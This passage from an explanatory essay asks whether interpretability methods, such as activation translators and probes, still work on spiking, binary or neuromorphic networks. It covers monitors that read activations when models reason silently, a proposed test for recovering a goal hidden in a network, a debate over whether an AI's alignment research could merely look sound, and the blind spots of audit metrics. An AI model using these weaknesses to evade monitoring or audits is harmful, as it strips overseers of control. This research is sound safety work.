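Most of these problems could also affect an ordinary dense transformer, so they are objections to relying on interpretability in general and give little reason to think it works worse on other kinds of network. The memory problem can also be partly addressed, because a stored plan can influence the model's next action only after the model reads it. A monitor could inspect the memory or probe the model during reading.

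How much the architecture matters depends on the technique. The critics cite Mamba, a newer architecture for which researchers had to adapt transformer attribution tools, but steering needed no adaptation.

### Principles that would survive a change of paradigm

The third group takes Noether's theorem as its model. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a proof that every symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics, although the original proof applied only to classical physics. It also helped physicists find quantum mechanics by narrowing the range of possible laws.

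The Telephone Theorem is one proposed principle of this kind for AI. Information that passes through a long enough chain is either lost completely or conserved almost perfectly. If each step preserves 99% of a signal, less than 1% remains after 500 steps, so anything that survives a long chain must lose almost nothing at each step. The theorem doesn't involve gradients or layers, but it gives developers no method for making a model refuse a dangerous request.

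Supporters of this approach point out that researchers who had studied circuits in image models seemed to start again almost from scratch when the field moved to transformers. Others reply that those researchers made rapid progress on transformers because ideas such as circuits carried over.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) gives some support to both sides. It argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable in both image and language models. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, with no change in size or training data. If this is right, the same approach works on both kinds of model, but whether it works at all can depend on the architecture. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay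 as a working hypothesis.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to transfer to companies' models with unpublished architectures, perhaps until fully recurrent models become the norm.

### How soon the paradigm might change

In early 2022, advocates of seeking general principles expected the next paradigm shift within five years. Almost five years later, developers still train the leading open models by backpropagation, though many of these models are now mixtures of experts. Whether the move towards step-by-step reasoning counts as a new paradigm depends on how "paradigm" is defined.

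Participants in a later online debate discussed whether the change to other kinds of AI would come before AI systems do most of the research. One side was certain that it would come before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argued that people therefore need to understand how alignment methods generalise beyond current systems, because otherwise they won't be able to tell whether an AI's alignment research is sound or only looks sound. They also doubted that a planet-sized computer would run neural networks whose calculations were all differentiable.

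The other side agreed that such a computer would probably use something other than machine learning, but argued that developers might first reach vastly superhuman AI by scaling up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Developers could also stay with deep learning to keep their existing tools, even if another approach were more competitive. With careful use of current methods, the risk of handing over to such an AI might then fall to perhaps 25%, or considerably less. People also wouldn't have to check the alignment research if other evidence showed that the AI had good judgement.

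The sceptical side replied that establishing this, and making sure the AI's successors stay aligned, is already the hard part of the problem. It accepted that a developer could refuse to change paradigm but thought this very unlikely. The 25% figure is a personal estimate. The plan also depends on developers accepting a less competitive system, possibly while their rivals do not.

Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) offers a rough forecast using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. The essay's figures match a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within s years is

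s / (t + s)

This reaches 25% when s is a third of t, and 50% when s equals t.

| Size of the advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |

The estimates depend heavily on which past advances count. Alexander also lists step-by-step reasoning, from 2024, as a landmark. Counting from 2024 would give a 25% chance of an advance of similar size within about eight months.

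An advance as large as the transformer wouldn't necessarily affect the techniques discussed here, because the recurrent networks that preceded transformers were also differentiable and dense. A replacement for deep learning would matter more, but Alexander expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to use deep learning too. He argues that AGI will very likely be a neural network because the human brain is one. But the brain communicates largely through spikes, so this comparison gives little reason to expect AGI to have differentiable units.

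Alexander also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling up LLMs still works. If scaling stalls, they will spend a few months trying alternatives and then apply their existing computing power to whichever works. This would leave alignment researchers little time to adapt their tools.

### Do different systems learn similar representations?

Optimists rely heavily on the idea that systems trained on the same world converge on similar representations. If this is true, researchers could find how an unfamiliar network represents honesty by matching its activity to that of a familiar one.

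The close matches between Mamba and transformers support this idea, but all of those networks learned from text by backpropagation. The evolved Picbreeder networks are a reason not to infer similar internals from similar outputs.

In a good test, researchers would train a dense network and a spiking or binary network from scratch on the same data. Converted models such as SpikingBrain2.0 would be unsuitable because they may inherit their representations from a dense original. The researchers would fit a map between the two networks on some topics, then use it to transfer a probe for honesty or harmfulness from one network to the other on different topics.

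The result would need to be compared with how well a probe transfers between two dense networks trained from different random seeds, and how well it transfers through a map fitted on mismatched prompts. It would support convergence if the probe did nearly as well as it does between two dense networks, and if removing the matched direction or bits changed behaviour. It would count strongly against convergence if the probe did no better than it does with mismatched prompts, on a concept that each network clearly represents.

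### Can any system's activations be translated into text?

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors need to inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes.

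Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show what such translation requires. In the method introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model, V, turns an activation h into a description z. A second model, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

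L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], with z sampled from V(h)

R learns by ordinary regression. V is trained with reinforcement learning because its output is discrete text, and it earns more reward when R reconstructs the activation more accurately. The model under study only supplies activations. No gradient passes through it, so in principle it could be a spiking network or a logic circuit.

Other parts of the method would be harder to transfer. V and R start as copies of the model under study, which can't work if that model can't write. Researchers would need a separate language model and a way to feed it spikes or bits. The method also begins by training V and R on summaries of the text that the model was reading. For a system that processes sensor data, researchers would need descriptions of that data instead.

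The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so they could easily miss a small but dangerous signal. The descriptions can also include invented details, such as a king the text never mentions. But editing a description can still change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used R to turn the edit into a steering vector. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

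Training does remove some irrelevant content. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that added a fixed sentence about Carthage to every description. The sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps, 12% of the run, because a sentence that never varies can't help R distinguish activations. A false statement that varies with the activation could be harder to remove, because R might learn to use it as a code.

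Some translation tools need a differentiable model. The Jacobian lens relies on averaged slopes, much like the danger-recognition readout for rounded models. The improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) groups similar activations and calculates separate slopes for each group. For a network of hard thresholds, a researcher would have to use surrogate slopes or fit the map by regression, as the tuned lens does.

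A convincing test would train a translator on a spiking or binary network in which someone else had hidden a goal. The translator would have to reveal the goal more often than a language model that saw only the network's inputs and outputs. Editing the translator's description should also change the network's behaviour in the predicted way. Success on one such network would answer the objection that translation depends on dense activations, though it wouldn't prove that the method works on every architecture.

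### Will dangerous systems descend from dense models?

A future system could descend from dense models in several ways. Developers could convert a dense model, as with SpikingBrain2.0, or train a new network to imitate one. They could also use dense models to help design a successor that shares none of the models' weights or structure.

These cases have different consequences for alignment. A converted model may inherit refusals and familiar representations. A network trained to imitate a dense model's answers may behave like that model but compute the answers differently. A successor that AI systems design from scratch may inherit neither the behaviour nor the representations, although aligned LLMs could still help researchers study it.

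How developers build the first systems with dangerous capabilities would help show which side is right. If they start from dense weights and keep a readable stream of activations, that would favour the optimists. If they train a discrete network from scratch and it overtakes models trained by backpropagation, the critics' concerns would become much more pressing. Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened if companies keep their architectures secret.

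### Audit rules and neuromorphic hardware

Regulators also make assumptions about how AI systems work. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that three common audit rules fit neuromorphic systems badly:

| Audit rule | Assumption | Problem on neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | More arithmetic means more capability or risk | Chips process spikes and may do little conventional arithmetic |
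| Inspection of weights | Auditors can examine a fixed set of weights | Weights may keep changing on the chip |
| Data records | Training ends before deployment | The system may learn continuously from its surroundings |

The EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). Kashif and colleagues illustrate the problem with this threshold using IBM's NorthPole chip, which generated 42.19 tokens per second per watt, compared with 0.58 for an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

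This example doesn't support their argument well. NorthPole ran a conventional transformer with 4-bit weights and activations, not a spiking network that learns on the chip. The EU threshold counts operations used in training, while the figures are for running a finished model. The H100 also handled one request at a time while NorthPole handled 28. The integer-only language model trained by evolution strategies would be a better example, because a threshold counted in floating-point operations, read literally, would not cover even a much larger model of that kind.

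The argument about changing weights is stronger, but it concerns on-chip learning rather than spikes. A spiking model with frozen weights can be copied and inspected like any other model. If a system keeps learning after an audit, even a purely behavioural evaluation can go out of date, so auditors would have to repeat it as the system changes.

Kashif and colleagues propose monitoring the share of weights that change during a given period:

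weight-change ratio = number of weights changed / total number of weights

If 500 of a million weights change, the ratio of changed weights to total weights is 0.0005. A sudden rise in this ratio could reveal new learning or tampering without anyone having to export the weights. But the ratio doesn't measure how far each weight moves or what that weight does. One changed weight could push a neuron past its threshold and alter an answer, while thousands of tiny changes might have no effect. Auditors could use the ratio to decide when to repeat a test, but a low value wouldn't show that the earlier result still holds.
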